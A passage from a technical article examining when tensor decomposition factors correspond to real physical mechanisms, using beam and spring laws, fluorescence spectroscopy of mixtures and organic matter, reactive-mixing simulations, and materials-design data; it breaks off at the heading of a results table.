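where $E$ is the stiffness of the material itself. Every variable only multiplies the result, so a table of stiffness over several materials, widths, heights and lengths has rank one. Apart from scale, its factors are $E$, $w$, $h^3$ and $1/L^3$. For heights of 2, 3 and 5 millimetres, for example, the height factor should be proportional to (8, 27, 125).

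If we plot the logarithm of each factor against the logarithm of its variable, we get straight lines with slopes of 1, 1, 3 and −3. Rescaling a factor adds a constant to its logarithm, which moves the line up or down, and switching from millimetres to inches moves it sideways. Neither changes the slope. For example, rescaling (8, 27, 125) to length one gives about (0.062, 0.211, 0.976), and the slope from the first point to the last is still 3. The law therefore predicts four slopes that don't depend on the choice of scale, although measurement error will make the fitted slopes inexact.

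The slopes are a much stricter check than the cosine similarity that analysts normally use. If the height factor were wrongly quadratic, it would be proportional to (4, 9, 25). Its cosine with the correct cubic factor, (8, 27, 125), is 0.988, which counts as a match by the usual convention, but its slope is 2 instead of 3. The slope check needs at least three heights, because any two points lie on a straight line.

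It also needs enough overlap between the tested designs. Suppose the engineer tests thin beams only in short lengths and thick beams only in long ones. Multiplying the height factor by 10 for the thick beams and dividing the length factor by 10 for the long beams leaves every tested product unchanged. The height factor's slope is still 3 within each group, but the jump between the groups is arbitrary. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) describes the general form of this problem, which can arise when the data do not fill a rectangular grid.

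Even a law with exactly one separable term per mechanism can defeat a CPD. A short, thick beam also deforms by shearing, so engineers add a second term to its compliance, which is the deflection per unit of force:

$$\frac1k=\frac{4L^3}{E\,w\,h^3}+\frac{6L}{5\,G\,w\,h},$$

where $G$ is the material's resistance to shear. Width enters both terms as $1/w$. If the engineer varies only width, height and length, the two components have proportional width factors, which makes them ambiguous. A fit could reproduce every compliance perfectly without separating bending from shear. Varying the material helps only if the ratio $E/G$ changes. For most uniform solids it lies between 2 and 3, so the two material factors would be nearly proportional, and small errors could undo the separation.

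### A law that adds

If three variables contribute separately to a total, as when the cost of a design is the sum of the costs of its parts, the law is $f(x)+g(y)+h(z)$. Its obvious decomposition has three components, each with one factor that varies and two that are constant. De Silva and Lim prove that at least three components are necessary if none of the three functions is constant. If one is constant, it can be added to another function, which removes a component.

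Rank three looks ideal for interpretation, with one component per cause. Unfortunately, the factors are not unique. For every non-zero number $t$,

$$f+g+h=\frac{(1+tf)(1+tg)(1+th)-(1-tf)(1-tg)(1-th)}{2t}-t^2fgh.$$

To check this, multiply out the first product, which gives

$$1+t(f+g+h)+t^2(fg+fh+gh)+t^3fgh.$$

The second product is the same except for minus signs on the odd powers of $t$. Subtracting it from the first gives $2t(f+g+h)+2t^3fgh$. Dividing by $2t$ leaves $f+g+h+t^2fgh$, and the last term of the formula cancels $t^2fgh$. The right-hand side is again a sum of three separable terms, so it is another valid CPD with the minimum number of components.

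The simplest example is $x+y+z$ with every variable either 0 or 1. With $t=1$, the three components take these values:

| Variables equal to 1 | $\tfrac12(1+x)(1+y)(1+z)$ | $-\tfrac12(1-x)(1-y)(1-z)$ | $-xyz$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Three | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The law contains no interaction, but someone reading these factors would conclude that the variables reinforce one another, each doubling the effect of the others, with a penalty when all three are high. The slopes don't help either, because they depend on $t$, which the data do not determine. On a log-log plot, the curve $1+tx$ is almost flat when $t$ is small and has a slope close to 1 when $t$ is large.

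Requiring non-negative factors doesn't solve the problem. The same law equals

$$x(1+z)+y+z(1-x),$$

and every factor here is non-negative when the variables are 0 or 1. This version suggests that $x$ works twice as well when $z$ is present, and that $z$ works only when $x$ is absent.

With two components instead of three, the fit becomes degenerate, with ever larger components that nearly cancel. Consider

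$$n\left(1+\frac fn\right)\left(1+\frac gn\right)\left(1+\frac hn\right)-n.$$

At $x=y=z=1$ the true total is 3. With $n=10$ the two components are 13.31 and −10, which add up to 3.31. With $n=100$ they are 103.0301 and −100, which add up to 3.0301.

De Silva and Lim, who credit the insight to Landsberg, explain why this works. The sum $f+g+h$ is the derivative of the product $(1+tf)(1+tg)(1+th)$ at $t=0$, and this derivative is the limit of a difference between two products. The argument extends to any number of variables, so two components can approximate an additive law in ten variables arbitrarily well, even though the law has rank ten.

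So an analyst who adds components until the error stops falling could stop at two, even if the outcome has three or ten separate causes, and neither component would correspond to a single cause. At $n=100$, the $x$ factor of the large positive component is (1, 1.01), which looks flat on a plot. That 1% difference contains everything the model captures about $x$, because the other component cancels the rest.

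### A law that does neither

When two springs hang end to end, their combined stiffness is

$$k=\frac{k_1k_2}{k_1+k_2}.$$

The denominator mixes the two variables, so the law is neither a product nor a sum of one-variable functions. A standard integral turns it into a sum of products anyway. For positive $x$ and $y$,

$$\frac1{x+y}=\int_0^\infty e^{-sx}e^{-sy}\,ds,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
k=\int_0^\infty \left(k_1e^{-sk_1}\right)\left(k_2e^{-sk_2}\right)ds.$$

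Each value of $s$ contributes one separable term, so replacing the integral with a sum over a few values of $s$ gives an approximate CPD. In each component, the curve $k_1e^{-sk_1}$ rises to a peak at $k_1=1/s$ and then falls. A pair of springs contains no mechanisms tuned to particular stiffnesses, even though the components look like a set of them. We could equally apply the integral to $k=1/(1/k_1+1/k_2)$, which gives factors of the form $e^{-s/k_1}$. These rise and level off instead of peaking, so they would suggest a different interpretation of the same springs.

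If the available springs have stiffnesses of 1, 2 and 4, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1/2&2/3&4/5\\2/3&1&4/3\\4/5&4/3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best single component leaves a relative error of 5.6%, two leave 0.2%, and three are exact. The exact rank always equals the number of different stiffnesses in the table, so a catalogue of 20 springs would give rank 20. The law itself has no finite separation rank, but a few terms usually approximate it well enough to be useful in computing. *Separated Representations and Fast Adaptive Algorithms in Multiple Dimensions* (Beylkin, 2004) approximates $1/r$, the form of the gravitational potential at distance $r$, by a sum of 89 Gaussians for distances from one billionth to 1. Each Gaussian is a product of one function each of $x$, $y$ and $z$, but the 89 terms do not represent separate mechanisms of gravity.

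The factors of a two-way table are ambiguous, so a fairer test uses three springs in series, whose combined stiffness $k$ satisfies $1/k=1/k_1+1/k_2+1/k_3$. If each spring has a stiffness of 1 or 2, the combined stiffness is 1/3, 2/5, 1/2 or 2/3, depending on how many springs have stiffness 2. Two components reproduce all eight combinations exactly. One has the factor (1, 1.140) in every mode and a weight of 0.314, and the other has the factor (1, 2.194) in every mode and a weight of 0.019. When all three springs have stiffness 2, for example, the two components sum to 0.314 × 1.140³ + 0.019 × 2.194³ ≈ 0.67.

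These factors pass every check in the previous section. They satisfy Kruskal's condition, so no other pair fits. They are positive, the fit is perfect, and its core consistency is 100. There is only one physical process, in which all three springs carry the same force and their stretches add up. But a reader would naturally interpret the factors as two processes, one in which a stiffer spring adds 14% and another in which it more than doubles the result. Adding a third stiffness to the catalogue would require at least a third component, although the physics would be the same.

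Recording compliance instead of stiffness gives $1/k_1+1/k_2+1/k_3$, with one term per spring, which matches the physics much better. But this law is additive, so the data cannot determine its factors uniquely. For these springs, stiffness has unique factors but no clear physical decomposition.

### Rank depends on how the analyst writes the table

The same eight spring measurements have rank two when expressed as stiffness $k$ and rank three as compliance $1/k$. Expressed as $e^{-1/k}$, they have rank one, because the exponential of a sum is a product. The number of components can therefore count mechanisms only if there is a reason other than fit to choose one of these expressions.

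A transformation can also ruin a good decomposition. Analysts often take logarithms of data that span a wide range. For the cantilever, that would turn a rank-one table with unique factors into

$$\log k=\log E+\log w+3\log h-3\log L-\log 4,$$

which has rank four and the same ambiguity as any other additive law. The logarithms should come after the CPD, when the analyst measures the slopes. If the law is additive from the start, on the other hand, an additive model is a better choice than a CPD.

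The choice of input variables matters in the same way. The area of a beam's cross-section, $wh$, has rank one in width and height. If the engineer records the sum $s=w+h$ and the difference $d=w-h$ instead, the same area is $(s^2-d^2)/4$, which has rank two and includes a negative component.

*Tensor rank reduction via coordinate flows* (2022) uses this dependence to lower the rank by searching for linear changes of coordinates. Its example is a Gaussian that has a high rank until the coordinates are rotated to line up with its axes, which reduces the rank to one. The paper also notes that nonlinear changes of coordinates can map any probability density to one of rank one. Low rank after an unrestricted search for coordinates is therefore not evidence of a simple law.

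The rank can also depend on the grid. A 2 × 2 × 2 table never has a rank above three, whatever law produced it, so testing only two settings per variable can make a complicated law look simple. A finer grid keeps raising the exact rank for the springs in series, but the cantilever's rank stays at one however many heights the engineer adds.

### Searching for laws through separability

An analyst can test for separability before fitting a CPD. Take two springs in series, each with a stiffness of 1 or 2. The four combined stiffnesses are

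$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.667\\0.667&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two diagonals of such a table have equal sums under an additive law and equal products under a product law. Here the sums are 1.5 and 1.33, and the products are 0.5 and 0.44. The corresponding compliances are 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and both of their diagonals sum to 3. Four measurements are therefore enough to rule out both laws for stiffness and to suggest an additive law for compliance.

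*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system built around tests of this kind for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data. The system first fits a neural network whose derivatives it can compute exactly. The mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x\,\partial y$ is zero if the law is additive in the two variables, and the mixed second derivative of $\log|f|$ is zero if the law is multiplicative. The system splits the problem wherever a test succeeds and repeats the process on the pieces. To find exponents, it computes the slope of $\log|f|$ against $\log|x|$, which also identifies $h^3$ in the cantilever law, and tries whole numbers near that slope.

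If the original outcome doesn't separate, the system tries 15 versions of it, including its logarithm and its reciprocal. It also searches for combined variables such as ratios and distances. In the law $\mu\sqrt{B_x^2+B_y^2+B_z^2}$, for example, it separates $\mu$ from the other three variables and then replaces those three with the sum of their squares.

Ibata and colleagues tested the system on 120 physics equations from the standard AI Feynman benchmark. For each equation, the system received 2,000 training points, 2,000 validation points and the physical units of each variable. Without noise, it recovered all 120 formulas exactly. Its standard version recovered 105 when the noise was 0.1% of the spread in the outcome, 94 at 1% and 56 at 10%. Derivatives are sensitive to small errors, and the tests become unreliable when second derivatives are off by about 10%. The benchmark also favours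 this approach, since known physical laws tend to be simple in the right variables.

The system also has the uniqueness problem. If a formula splits into $g(s,u)+h(s,v)$, any function of the shared variable $s$ can move from one piece to the other. Ibata and colleagues fix the split by convention, for instance by setting one piece to zero at a reference value. The choice doesn't affect the benchmark results, which are based on the complete formula, but an analyst's interpretation of individual tensor factors can depend on the convention.

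In a test on real data, the system received the gravitational accelerations due to the gas and the stars in rotating galaxies, but not how to combine them. The problem was chosen because astronomers already knew the answer. The best combination was the gas term plus 0.56 ± 0.14 times the star term, and independent models of stars suggest a factor of about 0.5. A curve based on this single variable predicted accelerations in 14 held-out galaxies to within a factor of about 1.35, while an unrestricted model using both inputs separately was off by a factor of about 4.5. The accuracy on new galaxies and the agreement with an independent estimate support this variable much more strongly than low rank alone would.

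### Tensors of coefficients

A tensor can also contain the coefficients of an unknown equation, instead of the measured or calculated outcomes in the examples so far. Goeßmann and colleagues study systems of many interacting parts. They write the force on each part as a sum of products of simple functions such as 1, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, with one function per variable. With these four functions and ten variables, there are $4^{10}$ products, so the equation has over a million possible coefficients.

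Physics reduces this number through locality, the principle that each part interacts only with its neighbours. In the Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou chain, masses in a row are linked by slightly nonlinear springs. Let $x_l$ be the displacement of mass $l$, and let $r_l=x_{l+1}-x_l$ be the stretch of the spring on its right. The acceleration of the mass is then

$$r_l-r_{l-1}+\beta\left(r_l^3-r_{l-1}^3\right).$$

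Multiplying out the cubes shows that the right-hand neighbour enters only through $1$, $x_{l+1}$, $x_{l+1}^2$ and $x_{l+1}^3$. A tensor train, which uses one small block of numbers per variable, therefore needs a rank of only 4 next to mass $l$ and 1 further away. If the ranks are bounded, the number of parameters grows linearly with the length of the chain instead of exponentially.

Here a physical principle predicts the rank, much as the cantilever law predicts slopes. But the blocks of a tensor train are not unique, so we cannot interpret them as mechanisms. The method can still recover the coefficients, and therefore the equation.

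In *A Quantum Inspired Approach to Learning Dynamical Laws from Data*, Fuksa, Götte and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to interactions among more variables and to forces that fade with distance. They report accurate recovery, even with noise, for the same chain, for rotating magnetic dipoles and for particles that attract and repel one another. Some of the systems were more than three times as large as those in the earlier work. They limit the powers that can appear in the equation, and argue that high powers generally indicate that better coordinates exist.

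Mao, Pickard and Chen (2026) fit the CPD, among other formats, to time series in *Data-Driven Tensor Decomposition Identification of Homogeneous Polynomial Dynamical Systems*. Each CPD component multiplies several weighted sums of the variables. In an ecosystem model, a component might describe how two groups of species jointly affect a third. CPD factors can be unique, unlike the blocks of a tensor train. But the factors for the three springs were also unique, so ecologists would still need separate evidence that the groups are real.

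### Separable terms used only for prediction

Many uses of separable terms require no claim about mechanisms. Beylkin and Mohlenkamp (2005), in *Algorithms for Numerical Analysis in High Dimensions*, use them to reduce computation. The computation required by most numerical methods grows exponentially with the number of variables, but for many operations on separated functions it grows only linearly.

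Liu and Hiabu use tensor factors for prediction, which they contrast with the usual aim of tensor decomposition, recovering the true underlying factors. Their method, Tensor Separation Learning, builds a model in stages, each of which is the difference between two positive separable products. They write that their factors should not in general be read as uniquely recoverable, because quite different sets can predict noisy data equally well. When they refitted the same stage to resampled data, some of the fits converged on two distinct versions of it.

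The curves are still faithful to the model, because each one plots the average of a separable product over all variables but one, which equals the remaining variable's factor up to scale. Plots of a whole model's average prediction can hide an effect. In simulated data from the law $x_1^2x_2(1+x_3)$, where $1+x_3$ averages zero, the average prediction was flat in $x_1$, but the curves for the separate products showed the quadratic effect.

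Predictive performance was mixed. Across 27 data sets, the new method was the best interpretable model on 5 and among the top three on 17, while an older separable method was best on 13. Separable models did especially well on social mobility data, which researchers already knew to be roughly multiplicative. On those data, the new method had an error of 9.48, compared with 17.65 or more for the additive and tree-based models. The older method had an error of 7.73 with at most two products but 22.88 with up to ten, so allowing more products can make predictions worse.

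In their model of Californian house prices, one component arises from the choice of coordinates. The first stage multiplies a curve for longitude, with peaks near Los Angeles and San Francisco, by a curve for latitude, with a peak near the San Francisco Bay Area. The product is also high at some inland points, including desert, where both curves are high. The second stage subtracts the excess there. This improves the predictions, but it is a correction for the use of latitude and longitude rather than a separate influence on house prices.

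## Where have factors been shown to match known physical components?

Fluorescence spectroscopy provides the strongest evidence that tensor factors can match physical components, because the physics produces a sum of products. A fluorescent molecule absorbs light at one wavelength and emits light at a longer one. The instrument shines light into a sample at one excitation wavelength at a time and records the brightness at many emission wavelengths. This gives one table per sample, and the tables of several samples form a three-mode tensor.

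### Why a dilute mixture gives a CPD

Under Beer's law, a sample containing a single absorbing substance absorbs a fraction $1-10^{-A}$ of the light passing through it. The absorbance $A$ is the product of the substance's concentration, the length of the light's path and how strongly the substance absorbs that wavelength. When $A$ is small, the fraction is close to $2.3A$ (within about 1% at $A=0.01$), so the absorbed light is approximately proportional to $a_i c_k$, where $a_i$ is the concentration in sample $i$ and $c_k$ is the strength of absorption at excitation wavelength $k$.

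The molecule loses some of this energy before it emits, and the shape of its emission spectrum, $b_j$, does not depend on which wavelength excited it. The brightness is then proportional to $a_i b_j c_k$. If a sample contains $R$ substances that don't affect one another, their light simply adds up:

$$x_{ijk}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_{kr}.$$

This is the CPD formula, with one component per substance. *Blind Multilinear Identification* (2012) derives it from Beer's law at low concentrations and concludes that the tensor's rank is the number of pure substances in the mixtures. The factors are the relative concentrations, emission spectra and excitation spectra.

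A chemist therefore knows what each factor should be before fitting the model, and can check whether an emission factor is correct by comparing it with the separately measured spectrum of the pure substance.

Even without a pure sample, basic physics rules out some curves. Murphy and colleagues note that the emission spectrum of an independent organic molecule in water typically has a single peak and overlaps the excitation spectrum by less than about 50 nanometres, and that neither spectrum changes abruptly. One of their models of the San Francisco Bay samples, with five components, has several emission peaks in one component and abrupt jumps elsewhere, which is a reason to distrust it even if it fits well.

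The concentration factor gives only relative amounts. If its value doubles from one sample to the next, the amount of the substance has doubled, but converting this to moles per litre requires samples with known amounts. The values for two different substances don't show which is more abundant, because some molecules convert far more of the light they absorb into fluorescence than others do.

### Mixtures of known composition

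The chemist Rasmus Bro used a standard test set in a 1997 tutorial. It contains five laboratory-made samples with different amounts of the amino acids tyrosine, tryptophan and phenylalanine in buffered water. R Documentation's *Amino acids fluorescence data* lists 201 emission wavelengths, from 250 to 450 nanometres, and 61 excitation wavelengths, from 240 to 300 nanometres. Across the five samples, that makes 61,305 measurements, which a three-component CPD has to reproduce with 801 numbers.

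*Supervised multiway factorization* (2016) compares the components of these data with the known amino acid concentrations. Its method selected three components by leaving out each sample in turn and testing the fit on it. The table shows how much each component's amount changes when an amino acid's concentration rises by one standard deviation.

| Amino acid | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
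|---|---|---|---|
| Phenylalanine | 7638 | 138 | 130 |
| Tryptophan | 140 | 11734 | −5 |
| Tyrosine | 87 | −72 | 8514 |

In every column, the two smaller effects are less than 2% of the largest, so each component follows one amino acid almost exclusively.

The method also used the known concentrations during the fit, so this was not a blind test. But it used them only to favour components whose amounts can be predicted from the concentrations. A component that blended all three amino acids would have been just as predictable, so the one-to-one match must have come from the fluorescence data.

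Fits without the concentrations also find the three amino acids. *Probabilistic PARAFAC2* (2018) uses a less constrained variant of the CPD that lets the profiles in one mode vary between samples. Both the explained variance and the core consistency indicated three components. With too many components, the standard algorithm returned noisy profiles that misrepresented the amino acids. A probabilistic version still recovered them with up to six components if it assumed equal noise in every sample, and with up to four if it let the noise vary between samples. So even with almost ideal data, the match can depend on choosing the right number of components.

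The Dorrit data are a larger test, with 27 mixtures of hydroquinone, tryptophan, phenylalanine and dopa. *Robust Low-rank Tensor Decomposition with the L_2 Criterion* (2022) fits four components because the samples contain four compounds, then matches each component to the closest published spectrum of a pure compound. Some spectrum will always be the closest, so the strength of the evidence depends on how small the remaining difference is.

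Uniqueness also helps chemists measure known substances when unknown ones are present. *Simultaneous determination of aromatic amino acids in different systems using three-way calibration* (2014) reports measuring the same three amino acids in cell cultures and human plasma, despite strongly interfering fluorescence from three unknown substances. An ordinary calibration could count light from an unknown substance as light from an amino acid. A CPD can give each unknown substance its own component, which the chemist can ignore without identifying the substance.

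### Bisphenol A in stream water

Factors are harder to check in real water because its natural background is not fully known. For *Detection and Quantification of Bisphenol A in Surface Water* (2023), Ingwani, Chaukura and colleagues collected water from a stream in Johannesburg and added bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastics. They prepared 120 samples with known bisphenol A concentrations between 3 and 300 micromoles per litre.

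Non-negative models with one to five components had core consistencies of 100, 100, 100, 67 and below zero, respectively. Core consistency drops when a model has too many components. The four-component model was chosen, and its split-half comparison gave a similarity of 99.9%.

One of the four components absorbed most strongly at about 275 nanometres and emitted most strongly at 306, where earlier work had found the emission peak of bisphenol A. The stream water on its own fluoresced between 325 and 600 nanometres, so the natural background probably did not produce this component. The identification is convincing, although it relies more on peak positions than on a comparison of whole spectra.

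The other three components resembled known types of natural organic matter, but one had a sharp excitation peak near 350 nanometres. Ingwani and colleagues suspect the model did not recover the true spectrum there. Adding the fourth component also lowered the core consistency from 100 to 67, so the model may have one component too many. The split-half result can't rule this out, because both halves contained water from the same stream.

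The study also predicted concentrations using partial least squares, a regression method that learns from samples with known concentrations. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.996 in a test on spiked samples, 0.832 on a validation set of 20 samples and 0.677 in cross-validation. Because they did not come from the bisphenol A component, they are not evidence that the factors match known components. Plotting the component's concentration factor against the amounts added to the 120 samples would have tested the factor directly.

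The spiked samples also contained far more bisphenol A than the local rivers do. The detection limit of the regression method was 3.5 micromoles per litre, or about 0.8 milligrams per litre. The highest level that Ingwani and colleagues cite for South African rivers is 89 nanograms per litre, roughly 9,000 times lower.

### Where the physics breaks the model

The derivation applies to samples that absorb very little light. More concentrated samples absorb enough to distort the measurements, as in the Swedish lakes mentioned earlier. Chemists call this the inner-filter effect. Suppose the instrument collects fluorescence from the centre of a cell one centimetre wide, and ignore losses on the way out. A fraction $10^{-A/2}$ of the exciting light reaches the centre, so the brightness is proportional to $A\times10^{-A/2}$. At $A=0.05$ the loss is about 6%. Doubling the concentration from $A=1$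 to $A=2$ makes the sample dimmer, with the brightness falling from 0.32 to 0.20 in arbitrary units.

To see what this does to a CPD, choose units in which $A=a_ic_k$. For small $A$, the brightness is then approximately

$$a_ib_jc_k-1.15\,a_i^2\,b_j\,c_k^2.$$

Beer's law predicts only the first term. The second is also separable, so a CPD can fit it by adding a component with the same emission spectrum. A single substance would then appear as two components. Because their emission factors are proportional, the fit could also mix the two components in many ways, so neither would need to have the right excitation spectrum.

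Chemists can measure the absorbance and correct each brightness value for the loss, or they can dilute the sample. Murphy and colleagues put the accuracy of the correction at about 5% for absorbances below 2. *Variability of Bile Baseline Excitation-emission Fluorescence of Two Tropical Freshwater Fish Species* describes models of fish bile that failed their validation checks until the researchers discarded the more concentrated samples and kept only bile diluted at least 400-fold.

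Scattered light causes a different problem. Some of the exciting light scatters off the sample with its wavelength unchanged, so it appears only along the diagonal of the table where the excitation and emission wavelengths are equal. Low-rank models fit diagonals particularly poorly. For example, a 50 × 50 table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 50. Analysts usually remove the affected cells and treat them as missing, or fill them in from neighbouring cells. Filling them in can broaden narrow peaks that cross the gap, such as tryptophan's.

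One substance may also quench another, reducing its fluorescence, and a change in acidity can alter a molecule's spectrum. If quenching dims a substance equally at every wavelength, the data keep their product form and the fit recovers the correct spectra, but the concentration factor will be too low in samples with more of the quencher. The fit would still look perfect, so only an independent measurement of the concentrations could reveal the error.

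Individual measurements can go wrong even without these effects. *Joint Tensor Factorization and Outlying Slab Suppression with Applications* (2015) calls fluorescence a very successful application of PARAFAC but notes that anomalous samples are common.

### Dissolved organic matter

The successes with known mixtures share two advantages. Chemists knew beforehand that the signal was a sum of products, and they had independent measurements of the ingredients, either from preparing the samples or from the spectra of pure substances. The bisphenol A study had both advantages for the one ingredient it identified.

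Much of the practical work has only the first advantage, and only approximately. Murphy and colleagues counted 238 studies from 2011 and 2012 that used PARAFAC mainly to interpret real data. More than 70% analysed fluorescence, and more than 70% of those, or about half of all the studies, concerned natural organic matter, the complex mixture that decaying plants and microbes leave in water and soil. None of the studies of natural organic matter could start from a complete list of the ingredients.

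The main argument for treating the components as real is that they recur across studies. Nguyen, Kusakabe and Takaoka (2024), in *Characterization and spatiotemporal variations of fluorescent dissolved organic matter in leachate*, found three components in 126 water samples from an old Japanese landfill. They searched OpenFluor, an online library of published components, for entries whose excitation and emission spectra both had a similarity above 0.95 to their own. The three components matched 75, 89 and 52 entries, from places as varied as rivers, seawater and soil. Nguyen and colleagues took these matches as support for the reliability of their model.

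Components can also respond differently to the same treatment. In *Photocatalytic degradation of dissolved organic matter under ZnO-catalyzed artificial sunlight irradiation system*, Nguyen, Nam and colleagues (2020) used light and zinc oxide to break down humic acid, a major constituent of organic matter. Of the salts they tested, bicarbonate protected one of their two components the most, while chloride sped up the loss of the other the most. A single substance is unlikely to behave in both ways, so the signal probably comes from at least two kinds of molecule.

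A good fit with two components doesn't show that a sample contains exactly two fluorescent substances. Humic acid is a mixture of many molecules, yet the two-component model explained more than 99.9% of the variation and had a core consistency above 85. The paper calls the components fluorophores, the term for fluorescent molecules or the parts of them that fluoresce. *A Fluorescence-Based Sensor Combined with Chemometric and Deep Learning Approaches*, a study of cow's milk adulterated with coconut milk, also used two components, which explained 95.7% of the variance with a core consistency of 98.7. Adding a third component reduced the core consistency to zero. Milk contains more than two fluorescent substances, but substances whose concentrations rise and fall together are hard to separate.

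Murphy and colleagues raise the same doubt about organic matter in general. Two-thirds of the studies published between 2003 and 2010 found fewer than seven components, although natural water presumably contains many more fluorescent substances. Some published models combine protein-like and humic-like signals in one component, and others show clear signs of having too many. They therefore accept that a component may represent a group of molecules with very similar spectra.

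Library matches are weaker evidence than their high similarity scores make them seem, because these spectra are broad. Two bell-shaped emission spectra, each 100 nanometres wide at half its height, have a cosine similarity above 0.95 until their peaks are about 19 nanometres apart. In the landfill study, the first component peaked at 395 nanometres, while the components from other landfills that the researchers considered similar mostly peaked between 400 and 425. They may all be the same material, but a similarity above 0.95 would not prove it.

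The names given to matched components are also uncertain. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Dissolved Organic Matter from Agricultural and Livestock Effluents*, found four components in farm water, all with library matches above 0.95. They call the second component tyrosine-like when they introduce it and tryptophan-like when they discuss the livestock samples. Both amino acids are available in pure form, so comparing the component with their measured spectra could help settle which name fits better.

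Natural samples almost always contain some substances whose amounts vary nearly in step. Alexandrov, DeSantis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Nonnegative Canonical Polyadic Decomposition with Rank Deficient Factors* that when the true factors are linearly dependent, noise can force a standard CPD to return independent ones. The substances would then seem to vary independently when they actually vary together.

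On balance, the evidence supports treating most organic-matter components as reproducible signals from groups of similar molecules, which is enough to track how the composition of water changes over time. Finding the same component in many places can't show that it is a single substance, because the same families of molecules, mixed in similar proportions, would also give the same spectra everywhere. Chemists could test whether a component is a single substance by physically separating a sample into fractions. If it is, its spectrum should not split into several different ones.

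### Simulated mixing with known inputs

Researchers know every process in a simulation because they put it there. Vesselinov, Mudunuru and colleagues simulated two chemicals that start in opposite halves of a square and form a product where they meet (*Unsupervised Machine Learning Based on Non-Negative Tensor Factorization for Analyzing Reactive-Mixing*, 2018). Three processes spread the chemicals: dispersion along an imposed flow, dispersion across it, and molecular diffusion, which acts equally in all directions.

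Researchers ran more than 2,000 simulations with different inputs, each producing concentrations at 1,000 times on an 81 × 81 grid. They decomposed the results with a non-negative Tucker model and chose the number of time profiles by checking which ones recurred across repeated fits. In most cases they found three profiles, which they identified with the three processes.

The comparisons with known values used the total concentration. The decomposition reproduced the simulated maps and averages well, while reducing about 200 gigabytes of data to 70 megabytes. Extending the time profiles beyond the fitted period also gave good predictions, except that they were too high when the flow pattern was strongly distorted. These results show that the factors summarize the simulations accurately. They don't test whether the factors match the processes they are named after, because different factors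 could produce the same total.

Vesselinov and colleagues based those names on the timing of the profiles and their response to the inputs. The first profile rises quickly, as expected from fast dispersion along the flow. The third grows roughly with the square root of time, which is typical of diffusion, and becomes larger at late times when the diffusion rate increases. This is reasonable evidence that the third profile is related to diffusion.

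Other responses fit the profiles' names less well. The researchers kept dispersion along the flow fixed and strengthened dispersion across the flow, which lowered the ratio of the first to the second. The second profile, which supposedly represents dispersion across the flow, then became less important at late times, while the third, "diffusion" profile became more dominant. This may be because faster mixing finished sooner, but the same thing would happen if the third profile represented late mixing of any kind.

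The number of profiles also changed. The flow with the largest vortices gave only two, and Vesselinov and colleagues concluded that the first combined both kinds of dispersion. The most distorted flow gave four, and they attributed the extra one to the boundaries of the square. All three processes were present in both cases, so the number of profiles did not match the number of processes.

The equations give no reason to expect one additive term per process. Consider a ripple in the concentration of a single chemical, in a uniform flow of speed $v$ and before any reaction. If the ripple has wavenumber $p$ along the flow and $q$ across it, it fades with time $t$ as

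$$e^{-D(p^2+q^2)t}\times e^{-\alpha_L v p^2t}\times e^{-\alpha_T v q^2t},$$

where $D$ is the diffusion rate and $\alpha_L$ and $\alpha_T$ are the strengths of dispersion along and across the flow. The three processes multiply one another. A full solution is a sum of such ripples, so its natural components correspond to patterns of different sizes, and all three processes affect each one.

Using a Tucker model makes the names even less certain, because its factors are generally not unique. Requiring non-negative values rules out some alternatives, but Alexandrov and colleagues show that even the smallest set of non-negative profiles that can build the data in one mode is generally not unique. Knowing the inputs would, however, allow a direct test of the names. If a profile represents diffusion, it should disappear when the researchers switch diffusion off, and the other two should remain.

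## Did tensor factors rediscover physics in materials design?

Chemists who decompose fluorescence data know beforehand that the signal is a sum of products, but materials designers rarely have such a law, because no simple formula describes how a printed structure bends, buckles and breaks. Pakala and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the factors of a CPD fitted to design data recovered known physical phenomena, and that experimentalists could therefore also use factors to look for unknown patterns.

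The claim about physics was new in 2026. Two earlier papers by members of the same group used tensor completion only for prediction. *Tensor Completion for Surrogate Modeling of Material Property Prediction* (Pakala, Ahn and Papalexakis, 2025) predicted properties such as magnetisation from chemical formulas, with lower errors than standard methods on two of four tasks. *Surrogate Modeling for the Design of Optimal Lattice Structures using Tensor Completion* (Pakala, Giera and colleagues, 2025) applied tensor completion to an existing set of lattice simulations. Those simulations are also one of the three data sets in the 2026 study.

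| Data set | Design variables (number of values) | Outcome | Cells | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattices | cell geometry (5), wall thickness (2), cell length in x, y and z (3 each) | stiffness, stiffness per gram | 270 | 270 |
| Crossed barrels | struts (4), twist (9), radius (11), thickness (3) | toughness | 1,188 | 600 |
| Electrospun fibres | concentration (35), voltage (23), flow rate (22), distance (22), polymer (3) | fibre diameter | 1,168,860 | 288 |

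The lattices are small plastic cylinders filled with a repeating cell of thin, curved walls. Their stiffness values come from computer simulations of compression, which took about 37 minutes each. A crossed barrel has two round platforms held apart by hollow, twisted struts, and a robotic system printed and crushed real ones. Electrospinning uses a strong electric field to draw a polymer solution into very fine fibres, and the fibre data come from many published experiments. The lattice table is complete, about half the barrel table is filled, and the fibre table has a measurement in roughly one of every 4,000 entries.

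### The model that predicts best has no readable factors

Pakala and colleagues compared four tensor models with six standard methods. Two of the tensor models, CPD and its smoothed version CPD-S, have factors that can be plotted and read directly. The other two, NeAT and CoSTCo, also pass the factors through neural networks, which makes them harder to interpret. The standard methods included a Gaussian process, which predicts a design's outcome from the outcomes of similar tested designs, as well as CatBoost and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

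Each model trained on 80% of the measurements and predicted the rest. In a second test, most of the training data came from one region of the design space, as they would if an experimenter mainly tested cheap or promising designs. The table gives the average $R^2$ over ten runs for seven of the ten models. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average outcome scores about 0.

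| Model | Lattices | Barrels | Fibres | Lattices, biased | Barrels, biased | Fibres, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
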